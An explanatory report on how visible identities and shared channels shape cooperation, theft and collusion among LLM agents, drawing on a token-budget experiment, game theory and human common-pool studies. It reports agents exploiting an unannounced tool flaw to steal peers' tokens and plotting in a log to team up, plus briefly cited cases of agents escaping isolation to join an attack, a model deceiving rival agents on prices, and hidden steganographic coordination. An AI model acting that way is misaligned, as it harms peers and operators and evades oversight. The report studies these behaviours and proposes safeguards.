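# How visible identities and shared channels affect cooperation and exploitation among LLM agents

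## What agents can know about each other and how they can talk

Developers increasingly run large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as agents that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Several agents may work in the same environment, such as a code repository or an online market. Whoever sets up that environment decides what each agent can find out about the others and how they can communicate. Both decisions may affect whether the agents cooperate, split into factions, join forces against outsiders or take resources from a peer they can identify.

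### Agents and their contexts

An LLM agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", according to *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* by the programmer Willison (2025). A tool is any function the model can request, such as reading a file or sending a message. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, divides the loop into planning, acting and observing the outcome. The model only plans, by writing text. Surrounding software, called the harness, turns a line such as "read inbox.txt" into an action, adds the file's contents to the model's input and runs the model again.

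That input is the agent's context. According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, it includes system instructions, tools, external data and the message history. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, normally stay the same while the agent works, so anything it has learned about a particular peer since it started must be in the context or somewhere its tools can reach. Many agents keep notes in a file for this reason. When the context fills up, the harness may replace the older history with a summary that leaves out a peer's broken promise.

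An agent learns about other agents from its prompt ("four other agents share this pool"), from a tool that delivers messages or lists participants, or from traces, such as a file with a new timestamp or a stock that is lower than the agent left it. Without any of these, it has no reason to think other agents are present.

Several agents can run on one model. Reid and colleagues call each running copy an instance and treat it as a separate agent because it has its own context. Two instances cannot read each other's contexts, but they may well act alike. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) attributes differences between agents to their context, surrounding software and model, and agents that match in all three usually behave the same way.

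Like Reid and colleagues, this report uses words such as "know", "promise" and "deceive" to describe patterns of output and their effects, without implying human understanding or intent.

### Forms of identity

When identities are hidden, an agent sees only what the group has done. If a shared stock falls from 100 to 80, the agent cannot tell whether one peer took 20 or four peers took five each, so it can respond only to the total.

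An opaque identifier is a code, such as a long random string, that distinguishes one agent from another and carries no other information about it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) describes "local identifiers" of this kind, which are unique strings that identify one instance within a given domain. A peer can use the code to *address* an agent, either by sending it a message or by naming it as the other party to a transfer. The code is hard to guess, so the peer must first have come across it somewhere. Names like "agent_3" are easier to guess, since anyone who has seen that one can try "agent_4".

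A lasting name lets peers remember an agent and link what it does now to what it did before. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) says that an identifier gives long-lived agents continuity across sessions and restarts, as long as their core attributes and memory persist. Reputation depends on this continuity, which is easily broken. The observer also needs a memory, which agents often lack between sessions, as Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity*. Reputation also requires that the named agent can't easily drop its name. Reid and colleagues describe agents that defect and return under a new identifier, as well as the Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many. Even a name that never changes may hide a change in the model behind it.

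An opaque code that stays the same for a whole run serves many of the same purposes as a lasting name. An experimenter who replaces names with such codes may therefore change how easily agents can guess or recall an identity without changing whether they can tell that two actions came from the same agent.

A group label is a tag that several agents share, such as a colour or the name of their model family. It lets a peer *classify* an agent it has never met, by applying an expectation about the group to that agent. Model family is a natural label because two deployments of the same weights have the same identity at the level of the model, however differently they behave in context (Otsuka and colleagues). A model-family label might even favour cooperation. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out an argument from decision theory in which an agent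 facing a near-copy of itself reasons that the copy will probably choose as it does, and so cooperates. But labels can also lead to factionalism, in which a group splits into clusters that follow a visible label. In principle, an arbitrary colour could divide a group as effectively as a model's name.

All of these identities can be false. In a shared text file where each agent types its own heading, any agent can type "From: D". A message is attributed if it appears with a sender's name, and authenticated if somebody has verified the sender, so that another agent cannot pass as that sender. Inside one service, the server can authenticate a message by adding the name of the account that sent it, provided that no agent can use another's account. Organisations with no common server can use cryptography. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes decentralised identifiers,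 which derive from a public key; the agent signs with the matching private key, and anyone can check the signature. Agents often "sign" a message merely by putting a name under it, and that is what "signed" means below unless the text mentions cryptography.

Authentication gives a peer some reason to trust that a message comes from its stated sender, but no assurance about how that sender will behave. Otsuka and colleagues argue that a credential verifying what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do, because the same model can produce different outputs from the same input. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US standards agency NIST, separates identification (which agent is this?) from authentication (can it prove it?) and authorisation (what may it do?). NIST's guidance is unfinished,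 and NCCoE is still soliciting comments through its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

Being identifiable also puts an agent at risk. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) warn in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that identifiers could let attackers target particular agents. A thief can use the name on a message to find the agent to steal from.

An agent's peers and its operator can see different information about it. Chan and colleagues stress that linking an identity to an agent does not mean making it public; a trusted intermediary can hold the information and release it when someone needs redress. An environment may therefore look anonymous to the agents while its operator reads a full trace of every agent's inputs, reasoning and tool calls. Conversely, agents may know each other by name while the company's own systems cannot tell them apart because they all log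 in with one key. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures in which 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared keys and only 21.9% treated agents as independent identities. Most of what follows concerns what peers see, and removing names from that view need not make anyone less accountable to the operator.

### Properties of a channel

Reid and colleagues define a link between agents as any channel through which one affects another, so a file system that both read and write counts as much as a messaging service. A shared channel is any place that several agents can write to and read from, whatever its builder intended. Reid and colleagues found that in mid-2026 organisations seldom built systems of explicitly connected agents, but agents working for different employees could still interact through shared documents, calendars and codebases.

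Channels differ in who can write to them and who can read them. If everyone can read a notice board but only the operator can write to it, agents can't use it to propose anything. A private channel is one that only some agents can read, so a subgroup can use it to agree on a plan before the others learn of it. Agents could in principle also talk privately on a public board through steganography, which means hiding signals in innocent-looking text that others can read but not fully understand.

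Entries on a shared board may or may not name their authors. Without names, readers can judge a proposal but cannot hold anyone to it. With unverified names, readers can hold the named agent to it, but a different agent may have written it.

Channels also differ in whether messages are permanent. In an ordinary shared file, an agent can promise restraint and later delete the promise, or rewrite another agent's. An append-only log accepts new entries but lets nobody change or remove old ones. One question Booth and colleagues put to the public is how to make agents log their actions in a tamper-proof and verifiable way.

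The last property is whether agents know they are being recorded. An operator can log a channel that is private among the agents, with or without telling them, so the recording and the agents' knowledge of it can vary independently. Reid and colleagues describe a test that uses this independence. It changes a stated condition, such as "you are being monitored", holds everything else equal and checks whether the agents behave differently.

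Agents can still communicate after a message channel is closed if they can see other traces of each other's actions. Prices on a public list, file names and the amount left in a shared resource all carry information about what other agents have done.

### One message, three uses

Cooperation is acting for a joint benefit, sometimes at a cost to oneself. Exploitation is gaining at a peer's expense by taking from it or deceiving it. Collusion is cooperation within a subgroup at the expense of those outside it. Hammond and colleagues note that the term usually implies secrecy, and that economists and lawyers call it explicit when the parties communicate and tacit when they do not. Outsiders can lose just as much to an open alliance as to a secret one, so collusion here includes both.

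In a small example, five agents, A to E, draw on a common pool, a limited stock where whatever one agent takes leaves less for the rest. The pool starts full, at 100 units. In each round an agent may take up to 10 units, and whatever is left then grows by a quarter, up to the limit of 100. If all five take 10 each round, the pool falls to 62.5 units after the first round and about 15.6 after the second. They split what remains in the third, and each ends with about 23 units. If all five take four units each round, the 80 left grow back to 100 every time. After six rounds each agent has 24 units, and the pool is still full.

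Now A posts on the shared log: "Let's all take four this round. I will too." Game theorists call this cheap talk because nothing binds A to it. The message is the same in every case below. The last column gives the equal share that would keep the pool at its new level.

| What happens after the message | Units taken by A, B, C, D, E | Pool next round | Sustainable share each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation: all five keep to it | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 100 | 4.0 |
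| Exploitation: A alone breaks it | 10, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 92.5 | 3.7 |
| Collusion: A, B and C have privately agreed to ignore it | 10, 10, 10, 4, 4 | 77.5 | 3.1 |

A monitor that read only the log could not tell these cases apart. It would need to see the withdrawals, and probably the private channel too, to distinguish a pact from three separate decisions to cheat. The collusion in the table is also exploitation, since it works by deceiving D and E. Where cooperation turns into collusion can depend on who counts as affected. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion in simulated markets, lists this boundary among the open problems it takes from a taxonomy by Idowu and colleagues.

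After the collusive round, the pool stands at 77.5, so D can work out that the other four took 34 units between them. If withdrawals are anonymous, D can retaliate only by taking more, which hurts E as much as it hurts A. Codes on the withdrawals would let D find E and propose a joint response. If the names persist, D can also disregard A's next proposal. If A, B and C all carry the same model-family label, D may come to distrust every agent with that label, including a newcomer that has done nothing. If the log does not verify who wrote each message, A could have posted the message under E's name.

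The same settings help A. Names let A, B and C find one another and check that each keeps to the pact, and they let A pick out D as the agent most likely to comply. It is hard to predict which effect will be larger, so experiments are needed to show which of these settings changes which behaviour.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory, such as the study of repeated games, derives what agents with stated goals and information would do. Its predictions apply to LLM agents only to the extent that their behaviour fits those assumptions. A demonstration, such as a single run in which one agent robs another, shows that such behaviour is possible, but not how often it occurs or whether the visible names contributed to it.

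A causal claim requires a controlled experiment, which runs the same environment many times and changes one setting, such as replacing names with codes. Its result holds for the models and prompts it used. Reid and colleagues note that LLMs are sensitive to small changes in wording, so two labels may produce different behaviour for reasons unrelated to identity. It also helps to distinguish between what the experiment varied (the label), what it measured (units taken) and what its authors infer (perhaps distrust of strangers).

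Long-running simulations give reputations and norms time to form. They are harder to interpret because each agent's behaviour depends on everyone else's, so a month-long run with a thousand agents is in some respects a single observation. Incidents and live platforms involve real stakes and unscripted behaviour, but the records are usually incomplete and there is usually no comparison case in which the names were hidden.

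Reid and colleagues use "validity" for how well a test result predicts behaviour in deployment, and Hammond and colleagues call for studies of how well tests and simulations match real conditions. Failing to find a behaviour is weaker evidence than finding it. Reid and colleagues observe that tests can show that a capability is present but cannot rule it out where the other side has an incentive to hide it.

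## A small experiment in which agents signed messages and took each other's tokens

In the September 2026 blog post *The agents, they just want to talk*, snats gave groups of five LLM agents a limited supply of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In one setup, the agents left each other notes and collaborated. In another, where every message carried its author's name, they took tokens from one another. snats got the idea from the Hugging Face incident, in which, according to METR (2026), roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents found a way to exchange messages and 700 of them joined an attack on the company.

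### The tools and the loophole

snats modified an existing harness called Pi and ran every agent on OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The prompt gave each agent the objective "to live as long as possible", along with its starting budget and the size of a common pool of tokens. It added that the supply would grow at some unstated time, and it told the agents to watch a shared directory for new tasks. No task ever came.

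Each agent had five tools, including `ls`, which listed the files in the shared directory, `read`, which opened a file, `write`, which saved text there, and `count_tokens`, which showed how many tokens the agent had left. Only output, such as the text of a note, counted against the budget, so reading a peer's note used no tokens.

The remaining tool, `get_tokens`, added tokens to the caller's balance. The agents saw two examples, `get_tokens(100)` and `get_tokens(100, 'common-pool')`, both of which took 100 tokens from the pool. If an agent replaced `'common-pool'` with a peer's name, the tokens came out of that peer's balance. This was a programming mistake, but snats left it in after seeing agents use it to steal, and never told the agents about it. The prompt did not forbid taking from a peer, so "theft" here does not imply that the thief broke a stated rule.

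### What the agents did

In the first setup, each agent started with 5,000 tokens and the pool held 2,000. The pool gained 1,000 after 60 seconds and then 1,000 every 300 seconds. The agents' names were random 64-character codes, and they could write any file in the shared directory. The first agent to realise that it could draw on the pool raced to claim it. Later the agents began to send each other notes and collaborate. snats gives no figures for how they divided the tokens and mentions no theft in this setup.

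In the second setup, each agent started with 2,000 tokens, and the pool again held 2,000. The agents were now named `agent-0`, `agent-1` and so on. They could read and write only one file, an append-only log in which every entry carried its author's name, and they had to write a reflection when they had nearly run out of tokens. The agents again rushed to empty the pool. They then worked out that they could use each other's names to steal, and discussed in the log how to team up and quickly take the other agents' tokens. In the run that snats documents, agent-1 took 1,750 tokens from agent-3, or 87.5% of its starting budget.

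If the tool could not overdraw a balance, agent-3 must have held at least 1,750 tokens at that moment. Either it had used no more than 250 tokens (a few short paragraphs), or it had already topped up. An agent that had just emptied the pool would have been an obvious target regardless of its name.

snats does not say who first proposed a theft, whether agent-1 announced its plan beforehand, or whether agent-3 replied. The order matters for what the log contributed. If two agents agreed in the log to rob agent-3 and then did so, that was collusion, and the log made it possible. If agent-1 worked out the trick alone and the others discussed it afterwards, the log played no part in that theft.

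An agent that read a plan to steal its tokens could do little to protect them, because no tool could lock a balance. It could object, spend the tokens before anyone took them, or take another agent's tokens first. A public threat may therefore have encouraged more theft.

The runs show that GPT-5.6 agents can find and use an unannounced way to take a peer's tokens without being told to steal. Barkley (2026) reports in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* that agents have also stolen in larger simulated worlds.

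### Did signing cause the theft?

snats introduces the second setup by asking what happens when agents must sign their messages, and then reports that "things quickly devolved". A reader could easily conclude that signing caused the theft. But the form of the names, the channel and the budget all changed at the same time, and any of them could have made a difference.

The smaller budget is a plausible cause. Before any refills, the five agents and the pool had a total of 27,000 tokens in the first setup and 12,000 in the second. An agent that emptied the pool at the start would have increased its balance by 40% in the first setup and doubled it in the second. snats does not say whether the pool was refilled on the same schedule in the second setup. If it was not, agents could get more tokens only from each other once the pool was empty.

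A more controlled experiment shows that a change in budget can alter how agents treat each other even when their names and channel stay the same. *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) simulates five agents that use energy for every token they generate, earn it by answering exam questions, and shut down when they run out. Each agent can see which peers are present, how much energy they have and what they did recently. The researchers changed one feature at a time and ran each version with the same five random seeds. When they told the agents to maximise the group's total energy, donations made up 29% of one agent's actions. Nearly all donations went to the two largest models, which used more energy per token and kept shutting down. When the researchers made every model use the same amount of energy per token, no agent shut down and none donated.

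The channel could also have made a difference without signatures. If agents share one file and one of them writes there that `get_tokens` accepts names, every agent that reads the file learns the trick. If they write separate files in a directory, some agents might never open the one that mentions it. Hansen and colleagues found that a channel can strongly affect coordination. When they removed the phase in which agents recommend actions to each other, the number of times agents wastefully chose the same job rose from 12.8 to 21.0 per run under competitive instructions, and from 8.6 to 21.4 under cooperative ones.

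Changing the channel can also change how many tokens agents have left, because talking uses tokens. Without the discussion phase, the largest model in the competitive condition stayed active for an average of 15.6 rounds, up from 5.2. Writing also used tokens in snats's experiments, so agents that wrote more had fewer left to survive on.

An agent could also guess numbered names and try them in the tool even if nobody had signed anything, but it could not feasibly guess a 64-character code, which has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible values.

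The difference between the setups could also be chance. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that when prompts are compared using one output each, random variation can look like an effect of the wording. snats writes of "sessions" in the plural but does not say how many there were or how many involved theft. The post links to one transcript for each setup and to a third from a run in which an agent called the thefts "THE TRANSFER WARS". snats left that run out of the main account as a special case that seemed too much like "rage bait". Timestamps in the transcripts' file names put the signed-log run about 18 minutes before the free-writing run. The post apparently presents the two in reverse order, so it would be wrong to picture a peaceful group that turned to theft once it had to sign.

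Results from other environments suggest that visible names are not enough to make agents attack each other. In one version of the Energy Society, agents could spend 10 units of energy to make a job worthless to anyone who attempted it. Only one agent did so, four times and only under competitive instructions, although all five could identify their peers and faced being shut down. The comparison is loose, because sabotage brought the saboteur no energy directly, whereas agent-1 gained 1,750 tokens. The Energy Society's models were also much smaller than GPT-5.6.

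GPT-5.6 has also exploited rivals without a signed public log. Dagens' *An AI was put in charge of a simple vending machine* describes a test by the company Andon Labs in which three models ran competing vending machines and emailed each other under human pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15 a drink and then charged $2.14. It was told to maximise profit and outperform the competition, which encourages such conduct more directly than an instruction to stay alive. The rivals still had names, so the case shows only that exploitation can occur without the log, not that it can occur without visible identities.

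### A name that worked as a password

A simpler explanation is that signatures made it easier to take tokens, without necessarily changing how the agents regarded each other. To take tokens from a peer, an agent had to enter that peer's name in the tool. In the first setup, it could do so only if it had seen the peer's code, for example in a note the peer had chosen to sign. In the second setup, every message displayed a name that worked. The agents in the first setup may have been just as ready to steal but had no name to enter.

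Computer security distinguishes between naming a thing and having permission to act on it. A bank account number identifies an account, but knowing it does not entitle a customer to withdraw money. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) applies this distinction to agents' tools. Giving an agent a payment tool lets it request payments, but whether it may pay a particular amount to a particular account is a separate decision. Software that checks only the format of a request will accept `acct_ATTACKER_999` as a valid account name, even if nobody has authorised a payment to it.

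The `get_tokens` tool had this flaw. It could change every agent's balance, and it used that power for any caller that supplied a name. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy, which *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) defines as a privileged program tricked into using its authority on another party's behalf. That paper and Mellafe Zuvic's mainly cover agents that make harmful calls because an outsider has planted instructions in something they read. No outsider was involved in snats's experiment, but the same check was missing.

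Each agent's name worked as the password to its balance. A 64-character code is hard to guess, but signing a message with it reveals it. A name like `agent-3` can be guessed even if the agent never signs. In most environments, knowing an agent's name is not enough to take its resources, so the thefts are a poor guide to the effects of signing there.

snats could have closed the loophole without hiding any names. The harness could refuse any withdrawal from a balance other than the pool. Alternatively, it could ask the owner first.

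### An experiment that would separate the causes

To find out what signing contributes, an experimenter would have to vary the names, the signatures and the budget independently. With two levels of each, the token experiment would need eight conditions. *The Interlocutor Effect* (2026) uses a smaller design of this kind to study how models leak personal data. Its four conditions vary whether the recipient is a human or an AI agent and whether the message is plain text or structured data, while the privacy policy and the data stay the same.

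Every cell would have the same pool, refill schedule and closing reflection, and would use a single append-only file. Signed and unsigned cells would then differ only in whether the harness adds the author's name to each entry. Testing snats's free-writing arrangement would need a separate comparison.

| Names and entries | 5,000 tokens each | 2,000 tokens each | How an agent could get a peer's name |
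|---|---|---|---|
| Random codes, unsigned | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Only if the peer reveals it |
| Random codes, signed | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Copy it from an entry |
| `agent-N`, unsigned | Cell 5 | Cell 6 | Guess it |
| `agent-N`, signed | Cell 7 | Cell 8 | Copy or guess it |

snats's second setup corresponds to cell 8. The first is closest to cell 1, which differs from cell 8 in all three respects.

If theft depends on access to a name, it should be rare in cells 1 and 2 and common in the other six. If scarcity matters, theft should be more common in the right-hand column than in the left. The best test of signing itself compares cells 5 and 6 with cells 7 and 8, because agents can get a peer's name in all four. More theft in the signed cells would suggest that signatures do more than reveal names, perhaps by helping agents find accomplices or retaliate. A stricter version would give every agent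 a list of all valid names at the start, so that a signature would reveal only who wrote the message.

The experimenter should also tell all the agents that the tool accepts peers' names. Otherwise, a cell might have little theft either because the agents declined to steal or because they never found the loophole. To study discovery as well, the experimenter could withhold this information in a separate set of runs and record when each agent first tries a peer's name.

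The experimenter would then repeat all eight cells with a tool that requires consent. An agent could still enter a peer's name, but this would only send a request, and tokens would move only if the peer approved the amount from its own account. Theft would become impossible, so the experimenter would count attempts to take tokens without agreement and approvals obtained through false promises. If signatures increased these too, their effect would go beyond giving agents access to each other's tokens. The consent tool might also reveal benefits of names that theft had obscured, such as loans between agents that can remember who repaid them.

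Each cell would need many runs, because five agents that read each other's messages do not provide five independent observations. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) tested this in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, using groups of eight copies of one model that differed only in a short private briefing. After 30 rounds of conversation, the copies' answers to an unrelated personality questionnaire had shifted more than those of copies with the same briefings and no conversation. The difference was about 0.18 points per trait and nearly the same in two scenarios on different topics. The researchers conclude that each interacting group should count as one observation.

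With three runs in each condition, an exact two-sided test cannot give a p-value below 0.10, even if every run in one condition has more theft than every run in the other. Six runs can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, and two of those are this extreme. With one run in each condition, as in the pair of transcripts that snats presents, the lowest possible p-value is 1.

*Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) offers a precedent for a more adequate number of runs. The first part of that experiment, which varied whether a group's leader was visible to the other agents, had 25 runs in each of six cells. The same number per cell here would mean 200 runs with each version of the tool, and each factor would compare 100 of them with the other 100. At snats's budgets, all 400 runs would use at most 7.8 million output tokens, plus any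 added by refills.

The experimenter would also have to repeat the experiment with other models. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes a simulation in which agents could attack each other or share resources. Of the models tested, only GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved aggressively.

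## What game theory and experiments with people predict

Research in economics and psychology on how identification and communication affect cooperation among people gives equally good reasons to expect that visible names will protect LLM agents from exploitation and that they will expose agents to it.

### When a defector can be traced

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Its standard model of cooperation is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points (R, the reward). If both defect, each gets 1 (P, the punishment). A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 (T, the temptation), and the cooperator gets nothing. In a single round, defecting earns more points whatever the other player does.

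Repetition can change this. Let δ be the weight a player gives to the next round relative to the current one, which can also stand for the chance that there will be a next round. Suppose that a defection is traced with probability q, after which both players defect for good, and that otherwise nobody reacts. Defecting once gains T − R. Getting caught costs R − P in every later round, and all those rounds together are worth δ/(1 − δ) rounds today. Cooperation holds if

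T − R ≤ δq(R − P)/(1 − δ)

At δ = 0.8, all future rounds together are worth four rounds today, so a player caught defecting loses 8 points. The chance of being caught, q, must be at least 0.25 for that expected loss to offset the certain gain of 2 points from defecting. At δ = 0.9, q need only be about 0.11. At δ = 0.5, every defection must be traced, and below that even perfect identification can't sustain cooperation. Perfect identification also can't sustain cooperation if the players know which round is the last. They have no reason to cooperate in that round, so defecting in the round before can't lose them any future cooperation, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

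When q = 1, this matches a condition in *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022), a survey of the theory. The condition doesn't depend on group size, so if everyone sees every action, cooperation is in principle no harder for a thousand players than for two.

Mistaken punishment makes cooperation harder to sustain. Suppose that cooperation also breaks down with probability f in a round where nobody defected, perhaps because someone forged a message. The condition becomes T − R ≤ δ(q − f)(R − P)/(1 − δ + δf). At δ = 0.8 and f = 0.1, the minimum q rises from 0.25 to 0.45. Showing names without authenticating them could therefore lose much of the benefit.

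If players see only a total, such as the amount left in a common pool, they can punish only the whole group. Wolitzky describes a result showing that when group members sometimes act by mistake, collective punishment works only if the players' patience rises almost exponentially with the size of the group. In a large group, one person's choice rarely decides whether the total crosses the threshold for punishment. Moving the threshold so that honest mistakes seldom trigger punishment makes each choice matter even less.

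### Cooperation among strangers

Cooperation can still survive among players who never learn whom they are facing. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, and Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, studied populations in which players are randomly paired each round. In the simplest version, every player cooperates until they meet a defector, and defects from then on. A single defection therefore spreads through the population until others defect against the player who started it, so a patient player has reason not to defect first.

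Defection takes time to spread, because the number of defectors can at most double each round. In a population of 1,024, it needs at least ten rounds to reach everyone, and at δ = 0.8 a point earned ten rounds from now is worth only about 0.11 points today.

This kind of community enforcement also punishes people who did nothing wrong, and one mistake can trigger it. Ellison found a version that stays nearly efficient despite a small number of mistakes, because it lets the population return to cooperation from time to time, for example after a public random signal.

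In Sugaya and Wolitzky's (2020) model, each player has a small, independent chance of being someone who always defects. If the population is anonymous and large enough, average payoffs fall almost to the level of universal defection, however patient the other players are. This happens because one more defector hardly changes how the others behave, so a self-interested player has little reason to cooperate.

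Names alone don't always solve this problem. Wolitzky reports that cooperation fails when any two players seldom meet, even if everyone recognises everyone else, because each player sees only one partner's action per round and learns too slowly who can be trusted. If partners can gossip about third parties before they play, cooperation becomes possible again under fairly mild conditions. Kandori showed that a community can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if each member carries a visible label, such as a reputation or a licence, that is updated systematically.

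A bad record doesn't deter people who can drop it by returning under a new name. Friedman and Resnick (2001) found that a community can respond by having newcomers always cooperate while established members sometimes defect against them. This makes starting again less attractive, but it also disadvantages honest newcomers.

### Agreeing on a victim

Names that help a group identify a cheat can also help two attackers agree on a victim. Suppose two of five agents, A and B, want to rob one of the other three, and the robbery works only if both pick the same victim. If each picks at random, they agree one time in three. If A sends B the victim's name, "D", they can agree every time. In a group of 20, which has 18 possible victims, they would agree only one time in 18 without a message.

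In snats's token experiment, a theft needed only one thief. Two allies would have done better to rob different peers, since the second to rob the same peer might find the balance empty. They would choose different peers by chance two times in three, and a message would again let them coordinate without guessing.

Attackers don't need names to choose the same victim if something else distinguishes it. "The agent that took the most last round" identifies a victim as clearly as a name does, if the environment shows who took what or lets agents act on such a description. If one agent stands out, A and B may both choose it without communicating. The economist Thomas Schelling called such an obvious choice a focal point.

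### Cheap talk and common knowledge

A's message is cheap talk, so whether B should believe it depends on what A wants. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) calls a message self-committing if the sender would want to carry it out once others believe it. "I will attack D" is self-committing when an attack needs two agents, because A gains nothing by attacking anyone else alone. "I will take only four units from the pool" is not, because A gains most by taking ten while the others hold back. By this reasoning, talk should help conspirators pick a victim more than it helps a group restrain itself.

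Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) analyses a sender, A, who knows something the receiver, B, doesn't. In its best-known example, A knows a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and wants B to act as if it were slightly higher. The number might measure how scarce a resource is, with A wanting B to cut back a little more than B would choose to. If A's preferred response is always 0.1 higher than B's, B can't trust exact reports because A would exaggerate them, but A can still credibly report whether the number is above or below 0.3. If the gap reaches 0.25, A can't credibly tell B anything about the number. Agents with similar goals should therefore gain more from a channel than rivals do.

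Cooperation also depends on whether agents know that others have read a message. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose each of five agents will limit itself to four units only if it expects the others to do the same. If A proposes the limit to each of the others privately, B learns of the plan but can't tell whether C has heard of it. C may be wondering the same about B, and both may take ten units to be safe. A post on a board that everyone is known to read removes this doubt.

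A private channel can't create common knowledge across the whole group, but it can among its members. If A, B and C share a chat that D can't read, and each knows that the others read it, a plan posted there becomes common knowledge among the three. On a public board, a plan to rob D would also become common knowledge, but D would know about it too.

A shared file that every LLM agent can open may still not be equivalent to a public announcement. An agent with no evidence that its peers have read the file is in much the same position as B with its private message.

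### People sharing a common pool

The simplest theory predicts that a promise to take less from a common pool will achieve nothing. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested this with three arrangements: talk alone, fines alone, and one discussion followed by the chance to fine. Ostrom (1998), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, gives detailed results from this line of experiments.

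In each round a player divided either 10 or 25 tokens between a safe option, which paid 5 cents per token, and a common pool, whose return fell once the group put too much into it. Players who couldn't talk overused the pool. With 10 tokens each they earned 37% of the maximum available, and with 25 they lost slightly more than they gained. Many followed a simple rule of putting in more if the pool had paid over 5 cents per token in the last round and less if it hadn't. Peter Deadman (1997) later programmed artificial agents with similar rules, and the agents' earnings rose and fell in the same way.

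After ten rounds, the experimenters let some groups talk face to face before each further round. The players then returned to their terminals and decided in private. They learned only the group's total, so they could tell that somebody had broken an agreement but not who.

| Arrangement | Tokens per player | What players saw afterwards | Share of maximum earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talk | 10 | Group total | 37% |
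| Talk before every round | 10 | Group total | Close to 100% |
| No talk | 25 | Group total | −3% |
| Talk before every round | 25 | Group total | 62% |
| Fines, no talk | 25 | Each player's choice | 39%, but fees and fines cancelled the gain |
| One discussion, then fines | 25 | Each player's choice | 85%, or 69% after fees and fines |

Players with 10 tokens broke their agreements in 19 of 368 decisions, or 5%. With 25 tokens, which made cheating more tempting, the rate was 13%. Players didn't know who had cheated, but they scolded the cheat in front of everyone, and Ostrom reports that this often worked.

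These groups cooperated well although nobody could trace a defection, so a channel can help even when withdrawals are anonymous. But the players talked face to face and knew who had promised what. An unsigned text log conveys much less, and the experiments can't show how much of the benefit came from the words alone.

In the groups that could fine but not talk, a player paid 5 to 20 cents to take 10 to 80 cents from somebody else. Most fines hit players who had overused the pool. A few seem to have been revenge against players who had used the pool least, whom others therefore suspected of handing out fines. Punishers on eBay also risked retaliation. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2013) found that in 2006 and 2007 sellers often rated buyers shortly after the buyers had rated them, especially when both ratings were bad. Wolitzky notes that in 2008 eBay stopped letting sellers rate buyers,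 probably because of such retaliation.

Ostrom also invited experienced players back to choose their own rules. Four of six groups agreed on a limit and a scale of fines. They earned 93% of the maximum and broke their agreement 4% of the time. The two groups that did not agree earned 56% and defected 42% of the time. Groups that could reach an agreement may have been more cooperative to begin with, so the rules may not explain the whole difference. The broader result has held up well in later work, and *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2009) lists the value of simple communication among the main lessons of decades of research.

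### Favouring an arbitrary group

People also respond to labels that reveal nothing about how anyone will behave. In *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination*, the psychologist Henri Tajfel (1970) asked 64 schoolboys to estimate numbers of dots, then told each boy that his estimates placed him in one of two groups, though the assignment was random. Each boy then awarded small sums to pairs of other boys, whom he knew only by code number and group. Most gave more to members of their own group, although they could not award anything to themselves.

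Chen and Li (2008), in *Group Identity and Social Preferences*, measured such favouritism with 566 participants. In the main version, people chose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky, joined a group according to their taste, and chatted online with their group about two more paintings. They then divided tokens between two other people. If both recipients belonged to the same group, they split the tokens almost equally. If only one belonged to the giver's group, that person received more, and the difference between the two amounts was 32% to 38% of the total.

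In games where their own earnings were at stake, participants were 19% more likely to reward good behaviour by a member of their own group than by an outsider, and 13% less likely to punish bad behaviour. Chen and Li estimated that participants who were ahead gave their partner's earnings a weight of 0.47 if the partner was from their own group and 0.32 if the partner was from the other group. In control sessions without groups, the weight was 0.43. By these estimates, dividing people into groups reduced their concern for outsiders (by about 0.10) more than it increased their concern for insiders (by about 0.05).

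Group labels alone may have less effect when favouritism costs money. Chen and Li cite a prisoner's dilemma experiment by Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2007), in which people cooperated about equally with both groups until the experimenters made membership more prominent. In a study by Yamagishi and Kiyonari (2000), people favoured their own group when both players moved at once, but not when they moved first and believed that their partner would respond. Yamagishi and Kiyonari infer that people favour their group because they expect its members to return the favour. If so, a better way to predict a partner's behaviour, such as a record of its past conduct, should reduce the effect of a label.

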